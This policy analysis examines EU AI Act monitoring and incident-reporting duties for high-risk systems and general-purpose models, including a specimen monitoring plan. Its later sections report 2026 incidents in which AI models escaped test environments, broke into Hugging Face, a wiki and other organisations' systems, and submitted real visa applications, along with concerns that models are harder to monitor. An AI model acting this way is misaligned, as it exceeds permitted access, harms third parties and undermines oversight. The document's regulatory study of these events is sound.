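Monitoring by capability would suit developers of general models, who could pool errors from thousands of applications and have the logs to count them. It works best when a reviewer can recognise a bad output by reading it. The harm to the man with the budgeting app would be difficult to detect this way. His chatbot may have summarised his spending accurately, answered in fluent English and followed its instructions, while each night's conversation left him a little more certain that it had chosen him.

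## The EU AI Act's monitoring duty for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act will require some companies to monitor their AI systems much as device makers monitor implants. The duty falls on the provider, the party that develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name. An employer that buys a recruitment tool and uses it on job applicants is the deployer rather than the provider.

This duty covers only high-risk AI systems, which the Act defines through two annexes. Annex III lists sensitive uses in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas's summary in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, and AI in a product covered by one of them, such as a medical device, can also be high-risk. The budgeting app's chatbot would probably fall outside both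 annexes, because helping someone track their spending is not a listed use.

### What Article 72 requires

Under Article 72, a provider must set up and document a post-market monitoring system. The system must "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime. Medical-device law uses almost the same words. The data can come from deployers or other sources, and the monitoring should be proportionate to the technology and its risks.

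The data must allow the provider to evaluate whether the system still complies with Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. That section sets the technical requirements for high-risk systems, covering risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how its system interacts with other AI systems. For example, a recruitment tool might start to favour applicants who used a particular chatbot to write their CVs.

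The provider must base this monitoring on a written plan that is part of the system's technical documentation. The original Act required the European Commission to adopt a binding template for the plan and a list of what it must include by 2 February 2026. Regulation 2026/1744, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed that requirement in July 2026. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 72* instead gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to adopt guidance that includes a template.

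The recitals, which explain the reasons for the law, call the new template "voluntary". According to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dropping the binding version lets providers tailor monitoring to their own organisation. But lawmakers didn't change another paragraph of Article 72, which lets makers of regulated products add the AI elements to their existing surveillance plans "using the template". A device maker could reasonably wonder whether the template is voluntary for its plan too.

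### When the duties begin

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | General start date of the Act, including Articles 72 and 73 |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements start for Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements start for Annex I systems |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older systems intended for public authorities |

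The first row is puzzling because the amendment postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, while the monitoring duty in Article 72 and the incident-reporting duty in Article 73 are in Chapter IX. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general start date did not change. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* follows the dates as written and lists both duties as applicable since 2 August 2026 to AI in the regulated products of Annex I, Section A.

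The European Commission gave a different answer while the amendment was still a proposal. Its *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a set of slides for national governments, points out that Article 6, which defines high-risk systems, is in the postponed part of the Act. Until Article 6 applies, no system counts as high-risk, so duties for such systems elsewhere in the Act may formally apply, but nobody has to carry them out yet.

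The Commission's reading is more convincing. Article 72 requires providers to check compliance with requirements that do not apply yet, so they would have nothing to check. Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the new dates, including every system now on sale, unless their design later changes significantly. The slides do not bind a court, but a provider that files no Article 73 reports in December 2026 is probably within the law. Makers of medical AI still have to report under device law.

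The exemption in Article 111 could last a long time. It covers a whole "type and model", so a provider that lawfully sells one unit before the start date can keep selling others of the same design without meeting the new requirements. A company that sold the first licence for its recruitment tool on 1 December 2027 could still be selling that tool, unmonitored, in 2035. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

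The idea of a unit suits a machine better than an online service that its provider updates every week. Under the recitals, a "significant change" to the design ends the exemption, but it is unclear from them whether retraining on new data counts. A provider that discovers a bias in an exempt tool might avoid the thorough redesign that would fix it, because doing so would bring the tool under the whole Act.

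When the Medical Device Regulation replaced older rules, it let many devices stay on sale under their old certificates but required their makers to follow the new surveillance and incident-reporting rules. The AI Act could have done the same for older AI systems. Monitoring a system does not require redesigning it, and older systems have the most users to learn from.

### Which incidents providers must report

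Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents. Under the Act, an incident or malfunction is serious if it leads, even indirectly, to any of these outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

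The reporting deadlines follow the same pattern as those for devices. A provider must report a critical-infrastructure incident or a "widespread infringement" within two days. The latter broadly means unlawful conduct that harms people's collective interests in several member states. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and 15 days in other cases. The provider can send an incomplete report and complete it later.

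These are outer limits, because the provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a "reasonable likelihood" of one. For a death, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. Under the text in Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, the 15 days start when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. If an employer using the system noticed a problem and took 12 days to tell the provider, the provider might have only three days left.

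After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. As under device law, it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the cause. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives examples, including updating software, changing log files and overwriting training data. A provider can still withdraw a dangerous version quickly, as long as it notifies the authorities first and keeps the evidence.

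### The draft guidance on causes and rights

The European Commission was supposed to publish guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. It issued a draft on 26 September and invited comments until 7 November (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The draft still appears to be the latest version. It contained numerous placeholders, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (*European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, 2025), so its details may change.

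Under the draft, an AI system caused a harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened without the system's failure. This includes harm that results from a human decision based on the system's output. If software misreads a scan and a patient suffers because a doctor relied on it, the provider has to report the harm. The same applies when a lender refuses a loan by relying on a faulty credit score.

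The AI Act's reasonable-likelihood test is stricter than the test for devices, whose makers must report once a causal link is "reasonably possible", and stricter still than the test for drugs, which requires only a suspicion. A clinician who thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a drug caused an injury could report it as a suspected reaction. A device maker would probably have to report an injury at the same odds, but an AI provider could argue that one in five falls short of a reasonable likelihood.

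The test is particularly awkward for discrimination. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 equally qualified women apply for jobs, and a recruitment tool passes 300 of the men but only 240 of the women. Without the bias, 60 more women would have passed. The tool rejected 760 women, so the chance that bias caused any one of these rejections is 60/760, or about 8%. No single rejection was more likely than not due to the bias, although the tool clearly harmed the women as a group.

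The draft partly deals with this by looking at patterns. It gives the example of a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. It would make infringements of rights reportable only if they interfere significantly with those rights "on a large scale", a limit that is not in the Act's definition. The Commission added this limit because authorities could otherwise receive many reports that need no action, a reasonable worry given the FDA's experience with repetitive device reports.

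But a provider can't know the scale of an infringement unless it has compared groups of people. Rejected applicants are unlikely to supply the evidence because they see only their own results. For this kind of incident, the reporting duty in Article 73 depends almost entirely on how well the provider monitors under Article 72. A provider that never compares men's and women's pass rates may never become aware of a reportable infringement, so the 15-day reporting deadline may never start to run.

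The draft would also limit reporting to incidents in which people used the system for its intended purpose or misused it in a reasonably foreseeable way, leaving out those that result from users' "wrong, unexpected use". This protects providers from blame for incidents they could not have prevented, but it also removes some of the most informative reports, because unexpected use is a common source of unforeseen harm. Drug companies record harms from off-label use and misuse for that reason.

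### Who receives the report

The provider normally reports to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, in the member state where the incident occurred. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days and must notify the Commission immediately, whether or not it has acted.

The July 2026 amendment created a second route. For some systems, the provider must now report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The operative text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers two groups:

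- systems built on a general-purpose model, if the same company or corporate group developed both the model and the system;
- systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, or are one themselves.

The first group has exceptions for regulated products, critical infrastructure, the courts, law enforcement, border authorities and financial institutions.

A model developer that sells its own recruitment tool will therefore report to the AI Office, while a small software company that builds a similar tool on the same model will report to national authorities. A fault in the model could produce reports through both routes, but all of them should eventually reach the Commission. The Commission could then pool them, much as the WHO programme pools drug reports from many countries.

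Whether it will do so is less certain. Device law requires the Commission and member states to monitor the central database for signals, but Articles 72 to 75 of the AI Act contain no such duty. Staffing could also be a limit. In December 2025 the Commission estimated that the AI Office would need 53 extra full-time staff for its wider role, 15 of whom could come from other posts. It estimated that national authorities would need 117 staff across the EU to do the same work, so centralising it should at least save effort.

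Countries could also miss incidents on their own territory. The AI Office must pass information to the member state where the provider or its representative is based. If a tool from an Irish company harmed applicants in Spain, the AI Office would have to inform Ireland. It could also tell Spain, but the new paragraph does not expressly require it.

### The narrower duty for medical devices

Under Article 73, providers of AI medical devices have to report only infringements of fundamental rights. They report deaths and injuries under device law, so they don't have to report the same injury to two authorities. A similar rule applies to some other sectors with equivalent reporting laws, and Latham & Watkins gives critical infrastructure as an example.

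The division works less well when one fault causes both kinds of harm. Suppose software for reading scans misses tumours more often in Black patients than in white patients. Each missed tumour that harms a patient should be reported under the medical-device rules, while the unequal error rate may be an infringement that should be reported under the AI Act. The individual cases are evidence for the pattern, but the two reports may go to different authorities. The draft guidance's example of the medical-device rule is missing, with only an empty pair of brackets after "For example".

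The amendment moved AI in machinery out of the main part of the Act. It requires the Commission to add matching requirements to the machinery rules, including versions of Articles 72 and 73. These should apply by 2 August 2028.

### How the duties compare with device law

Article 72 borrows the opening words of the device rules but few of the specific duties that follow them.

| Duty | Medical devices | High-risk AI systems |
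|---|---|---|
| Contents of the plan | Set out in law, including indicators and thresholds | Left to guidance and a voluntary template |
| Periodic safety report | Every one or two years for class IIa and above | None |
| Trend reporting | Significant rises in non-serious incidents | None |
| Public data | Safety notices in a central database | Registration details for Annex III systems; some AI Office decisions |
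| Product identifier | Scannable code that changes with significant software changes | Registration entry, with no equivalent code for each version |
| Denominators | Sales and usage figures in periodic reports; independent registries for some implants | No duty to report usage; no independent source |

The lack of trend reports may matter most. Suppose a recruitment tool handles 20,000 applications a month and misreads the work history in 400 of them (2%). After an update, it misreads 800 (4%). Each error is minor, so none has to be reported under Article 73. A competent provider will notice the rise and fix it, but neither regulators nor other companies that built tools on the same model will hear about it. A device maker with a comparable rise might have to file a trend report.

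Periodic reports would have helped with this, because companies must write them even when nothing serious has happened. Under the AI Act, an authority can ask for a provider's documents, but it has to take the initiative. With thousands of systems on the market, authorities may not read most monitoring plans in the technical files until something goes wrong.

The public will see even less. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the EU database for high-risk AI holds registration details entered by providers and some public deployers. Except for some sensitive uses, anyone will be able to look up whether a system, such as a recruitment tool, is registered, but Article 73 does not make incident reports public. An employer whose tool produces a strange ranking will therefore have no official list of similar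 cases to search, whereas a surgeon with a jamming stapler could at least find some, even though the FDA had hidden most of them.

The number of uses, which is the denominator for a rate of harm, should be the easiest missing figure to obtain, because software can count each use. Outcomes are harder for providers to obtain. The provider of a CV-scoring tool knows how many CVs the tool scored, but it is the employer who knows which applicants were interviewed and hired. Deployers, such as this employer, must monitor high-risk systems and inform providers "where relevant", which is much weaker than a duty to send regular figures. They must also keep any system logs they control for at least six months, which may be too short to reveal discrimination against a small group.

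The AI Act gives authorities some strong investigative powers. They can obtain full access to training, validation and testing data, remotely if necessary, and can demand source code when other checks have failed. The AI Office can also order a company to keep data and explain its system. These powers should make investigating an AI system much easier than reconstructing a broken catheter is for a device regulator, but they are mainly useful after somebody has become suspicious.

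### Can a compliance check find an unforeseen harm?

Article 72 seems badly worded for finding unforeseen harms. It requires data on "performance", which the Act defines as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. The provider decides that purpose and uses the data to check compliance with requirements it already knows about.

A hypothetical recruitment tool receives 20,000 applications a month and passes 30% of them. Then 100 applications a month start to use a CV layout designed for screen readers. The tool cannot read this layout, so it rejects all 100, including about 30 people it should have passed. This lowers the overall pass rate from 30% to 29.85% and would barely change the tool's average accuracy. The provider could collect performance data every day for years without learning that the tool was rejecting blind applicants.

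Article 9, on risk management, broadens the duty. It requires providers to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, and also to use the monitoring data to evaluate "other risks possibly arising". Article 72 requires providers to check their compliance with the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III, which include Article 9. A provider that looks only at its original list of risks is therefore not complying fully.

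If a blind applicant complained to an employer and the complaint reached the provider, the provider would have to evaluate the new risk, even though its risk analysis had never mentioned screen readers. Because risk management under Article 9 is a continuous process, the provider should then add the risk to the known ones and would have to address it.

Article 9 is weak here because it applies to whatever data the monitoring system has gathered. If the plan collects only accuracy scores, the provider has no data that would reveal the problem with the layout. Article 9 also covers only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or better technical information. It might not cover a tool that slowly made recruiters worse at judging applicants.

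So the law allows a search for unforeseen harms, and probably requires some effort at one, but does not specify how to search. Device law lists the sources a maker must use, including complaints, and the Commission could do the same in its 2027 guidance. The most useful addition would be a requirement to collect and read free-text complaints from the people the system affects, since deployers may be satisfied with a tool that treats some applicants badly.

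Anyone who suspects that a company has broken the Act, including those people, can complain to a market surveillance authority. A complaint is a little like a spontaneous report, but the person making it has to suspect an infringement. Someone who gets a rash after taking a tablet can report it without considering whether anyone broke the law, while a rejected job applicant may know only that they weren't invited to an interview.

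### The argument over flexibility

High-risk systems range from border-control biometrics to a three-person company's tool for sorting CVs, so no single template would suit them all. A compulsory one might also encourage companies to fill in boxes without thinking about how their own system could fail. The recitals also say that late technical standards and slow preparation by national governments made compliance harder than lawmakers had expected. Small companies would find it hardest to prepare for rules whose details did not exist yet.

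Monitoring is mandatory even though the template is voluntary. Latham & Watkins put the maximum fine for failing to report incidents at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A provider with a poor monitoring plan may also have trouble showing that it complies with Article 72.

The case against this flexibility is that the company with the most to lose from bad results chooses what to measure. It can set a lenient threshold, as the sensor maker in the earlier example could, or leave out the groups most likely to have poor results. Authorities will struggle to compare plans that arrive in many different formats. If the Commission waits until its deadline to publish the guidance, providers of Annex III systems will receive it only three months before they need a working plan.

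The supporters are right that a hospital and a recruitment company should not have to use the same statistical methods, but the critics have the better argument on content. Both organisations could state in advance what data they will collect, what they will compare it with, how often they will check it, which result will make them act and who must act. These five compulsory fields would be a small burden even for a three-person company, and an authority could read them in a few minutes.

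### A specimen plan

This plan is for the recruitment tool in the examples above, which receives 20,000 applications a month from several employers and passes about 30% to a human recruiter.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Data | Applications and passes by job, software version, sex and age; disability and ethnicity where applicants volunteer them and the law allows it; recruiters' overrides; complaints in full; 400 randomly chosen rejections a month |
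| Comparator | Other applicants for the same jobs in the same period; for the 400 rejections, the judgement of two recruiters who cannot see the tool's score |
| Review interval | Monthly, with a second calculation over the past 12 months; also after each new version |
| Alarm threshold | A group's pass rate is at least 3 percentage points and at least three standard errors below the comparator; or either recruiter finds an unexplained rejection of a qualified applicant |
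| Responsible person | Head of product safety, who can suspend the tool and does not report to the sales director |

Disability and ethnicity are "special categories" of personal data, which EU law protects strictly. The amended Act lets providers process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in a high-risk system, but they must apply safeguards and delete the data afterwards. Without that permission, providers could test for some kinds of discrimination only indirectly.

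The threshold has two parts because the groups differ so much in size. With pass rates near 30%, the standard error of the gap between two groups of n₁ and n₂ people is about

√(0.3 × 0.7 × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)).

For 10,000 women and 10,000 men, the standard error is 0.65 percentage points. Three standard errors come to about 2 points, which is below the 3-point limit, so a gap must reach 3 points to raise an alarm. If only 200 applicants a month are over 60, the standard error is 3.3 points, and the gap would have to reach almost 10 points. Over 12 months, 2,400 such applicants would bring the standard error down to 0.94 points, and a 3-point gap would be enough. The provider therefore needs employers to keep the data for at least a year, twice the legal minimum for logs.

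A gap does not prove discrimination, since applicants in one group may have less relevant experience. The two recruiters help check this by judging a sample of the same applications without the tool. They may also find faults that nobody thought to measure. If they found no wrongful rejections among the 400, by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as 3/400, or 0.75%, which would be about 105 wrongful rejections among the month's 14,000.

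The plan has no row for screen readers. But if the tool wrongly rejects 30 blind applicants a month, a monthly sample of 400 has about a 58% chance of including at least one of them, rising to 92% over three months. If one is included, the recruiters would see a qualified applicant with no obvious reason for rejection. They should write down anything unusual about the application, including its layout, because the plan has no code for that either.

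## EU monitoring and reporting duties for general-purpose AI models

The AI Act classifies the budgeting app in the earlier example as an AI system and the model underneath it as a general-purpose AI model. Latham & Watkins describe a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that companies can build into many applications. Articles 72 and 73 apply only to high-risk systems, so they don't cover a model on its own, and they cover a chatbot built on it only if the chatbot's use is high-risk.

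Developers of the most capable models have separate duties under Article 55, which applies to any "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from attack and report serious incidents. A companion app built on a small model could therefore fall outside both Article 72 and Article 55, however many people use it.

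act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the main surveillance duty in Article 55, which is to "keep track of, document and report" relevant information about serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Article 55 doesn't require a monitoring plan like the one in Article 72. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* states that most of the relevant providers have signed it. The others must show compliance in another adequate way.

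### What signatories must monitor

The Code's monitoring rules are in its Safety and Security chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Under Measure 3.5, signatories must carry out "appropriate" post-market monitoring from a model's release until its retirement. They gather information about what the model can do, how it tends to behave and what effects it has, and use it to check whether the model's systemic risks are still acceptable.

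The Code lists 11 example methods, which fall into four broad groups:

- collecting user feedback, anonymous reports, incident forms and reports of flaws in return for a reward;
- talking to affected groups, supporting outside research and setting up community evaluations;
- watching software repositories, known malware, forums and social media for patterns of use;
- analysing logs in ways that protect privacy, recording breaches of the rules on use, and monitoring things outsiders cannot see, such as a model's hidden reasoning.

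Together, these examples would make a good surveillance system because they combine spontaneous reports with data that doesn't depend on someone suspecting harm. But signatories only have to "take into account" the examples, so a developer could analyse its logs thoroughly without ever giving worried relatives a way to report harm.

A signatory must also monitor its model inside its own products. The Code has no matching requirement for products that other companies build on the model. In the budgeting-app case, the model's developer might have had the conversations on its servers, but Measure 3.5 would not have required it to find out that the user was in hospital.

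Signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, except models that count as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. Evaluators should also get the models' reasoning, where available, and the versions with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days.

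Evaluators could use this access to discover that a model encourages delusions described by a simulated user. They could not learn how often this happens with real users, because the Code gives them access to the model but not to users' conversations.

### How a finding becomes a recognised risk

Signatories must use what they learn from monitoring to update their list of risks, which makes the Code more useful for finding unforeseen harms than a simple compliance check. For example, if a developer received 40 accounts of users who became delusional, and its risk assessment had never mentioned delusions, it would have to use those accounts to update its list.

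Under Measure 2.1, the developer first lists risks that could be systemic, drawing on its monitoring data, serious incidents, near misses and information about similar models. The Code names "public mental health" as an area to consider, so delusions should go on the list. The developer then analyses the nature and sources of each risk and decides which are systemic.

A developer could easily exclude delusions at that last step. To be systemic, a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely. Weak models can flatter users too, so the developer might conclude that the risk isn't specific to advanced models. It could also conclude the opposite, because long memory and fluent persuasion make the problem worse. The developer makes this decision itself, although it must describe its process to the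 AI Office.

The Code also names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation covers the "strategic distortion" of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. A chatbot that agrees too readily with one user at a time doesn't fit that description well.

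The narrow scope was deliberate. The chairs who led the drafting assumed the rules would cover only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the chapter, they urged the Commission to apply the obligations only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. That scope is reasonable for rules against catastrophes, but it leaves out many of the harms that drug-style surveillance is good at finding.

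If a risk stays on the list, the developer must estimate its probability and severity and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it. Later incidents and near misses can trigger a new assessment. For its most capable models, a signatory must also update its report to the AI Office at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model hasn't changed. This is the closest equivalent in the AI Act's regime to a device maker's periodic safety report.

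### Commitment 9 on serious incidents

Commitment 9 has no equivalent filter for systemic risk. It applies to serious incidents throughout a model's life, and its deadlines run from the day the developer becomes aware that its model was involved.

| Harm to which the model contributed | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
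| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to mental or physical health, property or the environment; infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |

A developer must report if it has established, or suspects "with reasonable likelihood", that its model caused the harm. It should look for incidents in its own data and in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. It must also tell users and the companies that build on its model about any direct reporting channels.

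The initial report gives the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence, the developer's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. An analysis of the root cause and any related patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses, can follow later. Until the incident is resolved, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days of resolution.

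If a developer learned on 1 March that its model had contributed to a death, it would have to report by 11 March. An update would be due by 8 April. If the developer resolved the incident on 20 April, the final report would be due by 19 June. The developer must keep documentation of the incident for at least five years.

Under these rules, the brother's nine days in hospital could qualify for a report, since the Code explicitly includes serious harm to mental health. That is a big improvement on California's law, which would not cover his case. But his sister's account would have to reach the model's developer, and the developer would have to consider it reasonably likely that the model had contributed to the harm.

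The Code also lets developers add similar incidents to the report on the first one if they occur before that report is due. This avoids repetitive paperwork, but the FDA's experience with summary reporting shows how easily individual events can go uncounted.

### The Commission's template

On 4 November 2025, the Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models. Its fields follow the information required under Commitment 9, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025) describes the Commission's aim as consistent and transparent reporting.

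The law firm act legal noticed that the template has no field for marking a report as initial, intermediate or final. One long-running incident could produce half a dozen reports, and unless staff link them correctly, a later count could treat them as separate incidents. Drug databases have the same problem with duplicates.

The nine required items are also mostly descriptive. Developers don't have to choose from a common list of harms, as drug companies do with MedDRA, or state how many people used the model. Each report could serve as a good case history, but the AI Office would find it difficult to compare 50 of them or calculate how often a harm occurs.

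### What OpenAI reported after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models left a test environment during an internal evaluation and compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Arnold and Llerena (2026) report in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July and that OpenAI revealed its models' role five days later.

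OpenAI also notified the AI Office. The legal commentary *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. California officials said the same incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

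A similar event could escape the EU duty because of how the Act defines a serious incident. The Code gives cybersecurity breaches their own five-day deadline, but the Act's definition doesn't mention them, and under the Code, the Act's definitions prevail. A breach may therefore count only if it also leads to one of the harms in the Act, such as serious harm to property. If an agent broke into a company's network, copied nothing important and left, its developer could argue that no serious incident had occurred.

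The other weak point is testing before release. The agents in the July incident ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased OpenAI model. If the unreleased model had acted alone, OpenAI might have argued that the duty didn't apply because that model was not on the EU market. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the same doubt about whether the Act covers models that escape from tests. The Code's Commitment 9 covers a model's whole life, including development before release, but the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the law. Its post-market monitoring starts only at release.

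OpenAI has also reported an event that may not have met the threshold, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki. In September the Commission confirmed that it had received a serious incident report. Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running and any harm to property was slight. The Code states that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may make companies more willing to report doubtful cases.

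Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said when the wiki report arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether it was prompt. It is good that OpenAI reported the event, but a regulator can't rely on every company to do the same. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes companies as still deciding how, when and what to report after such incidents.

### The Commission's questions in November

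The duties in Article 55 had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident. It can now demand information and access to models, require safeguards, impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover, and have a model withdrawn. It prefers to start with technical discussions. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August.

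In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

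The Commission's first question asked the developers for a basic count of incidents, presumably because they did not have to report some of them. A drug regulator can look up how many reports it has received on a product.

It may also struggle to check the answers. Uuk describes an open letter in which several civil society groups argue that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify them, including evaluation results. The Commission can demand access to a model, which would help it test how the model behaves now, but not count what happened during last spring's tests.

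### Near misses and minor events

Signatories must consider near misses when they identify risks, and a near miss can require them to update their safety framework or their report on a model. A serious incident report must also include any connected patterns, such as near-miss data, though Hennis counts only the first three uses of near misses.

However, developers don't have to file a separate report for a near miss. If an agent tried to shut down a hospital's network and failed only because a password had expired, the AI Office might first hear of it months later, in an updated report on the model. It might never hear of it if the developer decided that the event did not undermine the model's risk assessment. GovAI recommends making near misses reportable and extending the rules to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

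Minor events are even less likely to reach the AI Office. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to complete a practice version of a U.S. government form. When the practice version failed to load, the model found the real website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The government processed none of them, and Anthropic itself disclosed the episode.

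None of the 20 applications would count as a serious incident under EU law, and calling them near misses would be an exaggeration. A safety team would still want to know about repeated action outside a test before a model did something worse. Device makers must report significant rises in minor incidents, but neither Article 55 nor the Code contains an equivalent rule.

### Pooling reports across developers

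Combining reports from several developers could reveal a pattern that none of them would notice alone, as combining reports from different countries does in the WHO drug programme. This works only if all the developers define near misses and look for them in the same way.

The AI Office is well placed to look for signals in the combined reports from different companies, since every serious incident report on these models should reach it. At a meeting of the Act's advisory forum on 16 November, it presented a review of technological developments that included incidents, so it evidently does some work across companies. But neither Article 55 nor the Code sets out a procedure for finding such signals, and the AI Office doesn't receive reports of near misses, which would make up most of the data.

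Under the Code, a serious incident or near miss involving a "similar model" can be a reason for a developer to update its own risk assessment, even if another company made that model. But the EU regime does not require developers to share lessons routinely, as GovAI points out, so a developer may not know that such an event has occurred.

The incidents of 2026 show why sharing incident information matters. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's models had hacked into three organisations during testing. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). OpenAI's public statement gave other developers a reason to check their own tests, which a confidential report to the AI Office would not have done.

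### What people outside the companies can detect

Signatories publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They don't have to publish incident reports or counts, so outside researchers can't run the kinds of analyses that anyone can run on the FDA's drug reports, though those analyses are often flawed.

Outsiders have some ways to raise a concern. Independent evaluators can test models, and companies that build on a model can complain to the AI Office about its developer. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a formal alert about a model. Fortune describes two confidential tools the Commission has set up for reporting illegal conduct, one for technology workers and one for users.

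These routes work best for people who already suspect a particular company or model. Someone whose relative became delusional after using a chatbot can complain to the developer, but the EU has no public collection of similar complaints about different chatbots. The developer is often the only party that could notice a pattern.

GovAI adds that the EU rules do not require an independent investigation, even after a serious incident. The developer writes the root-cause analysis of its own model's failure. The AI Office can question that analysis and demand more evidence, but to do so it has to know what to ask about.

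### Confidentiality and workload

There are good reasons not to publish every report in full. A detailed account of how a model evaded a safeguard could help attackers, and a report on a user's mental breakdown could identify the user. Article 78 of the AI Act protects confidential information, including trade secrets, and companies may be more candid if they know competitors won't read their reports. The case for confidentiality is strongest for the chain of events and the root cause, which are also what other developers most need.

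The reasons for confidentiality are much weaker for basic figures. Each quarter, the AI Office could publish the number of incidents by type of harm, removing company names where necessary, as in aviation's confidential scheme. It could also send technical warnings privately to other developers. With so few developers, though, readers might guess which company had reported an unusual event, so the AI Office would sometimes need to delay or combine the figures.

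Staff time is a more serious limit. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), and Fortune reports that the AI Office is adding 38. The Code's chairs wanted 100 people in the AI safety unit and 200 working on the Act overall. They also warned that, because of urgent deadlines, nobody was assigned to follow developments at the frontier of AI.

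Reports of near misses could overwhelm an office of that size. If the AI Office received 20 serious incident reports a year, and near misses were 300 times as common, as one health care estimate suggests they can be, reporting every near miss would add 6,000 reports a year. That is about 167 for each of the 36 people in the evaluation unit, who also have other work.

The AI Office could require every developer to send a quarterly table of near misses and repeated minor events, rather than a separate report on each near miss. The table would briefly describe anything new, and developers would keep the underlying records for inspection. Fifteen developers would produce 60 tables a year, which even the Office's present staff could read.
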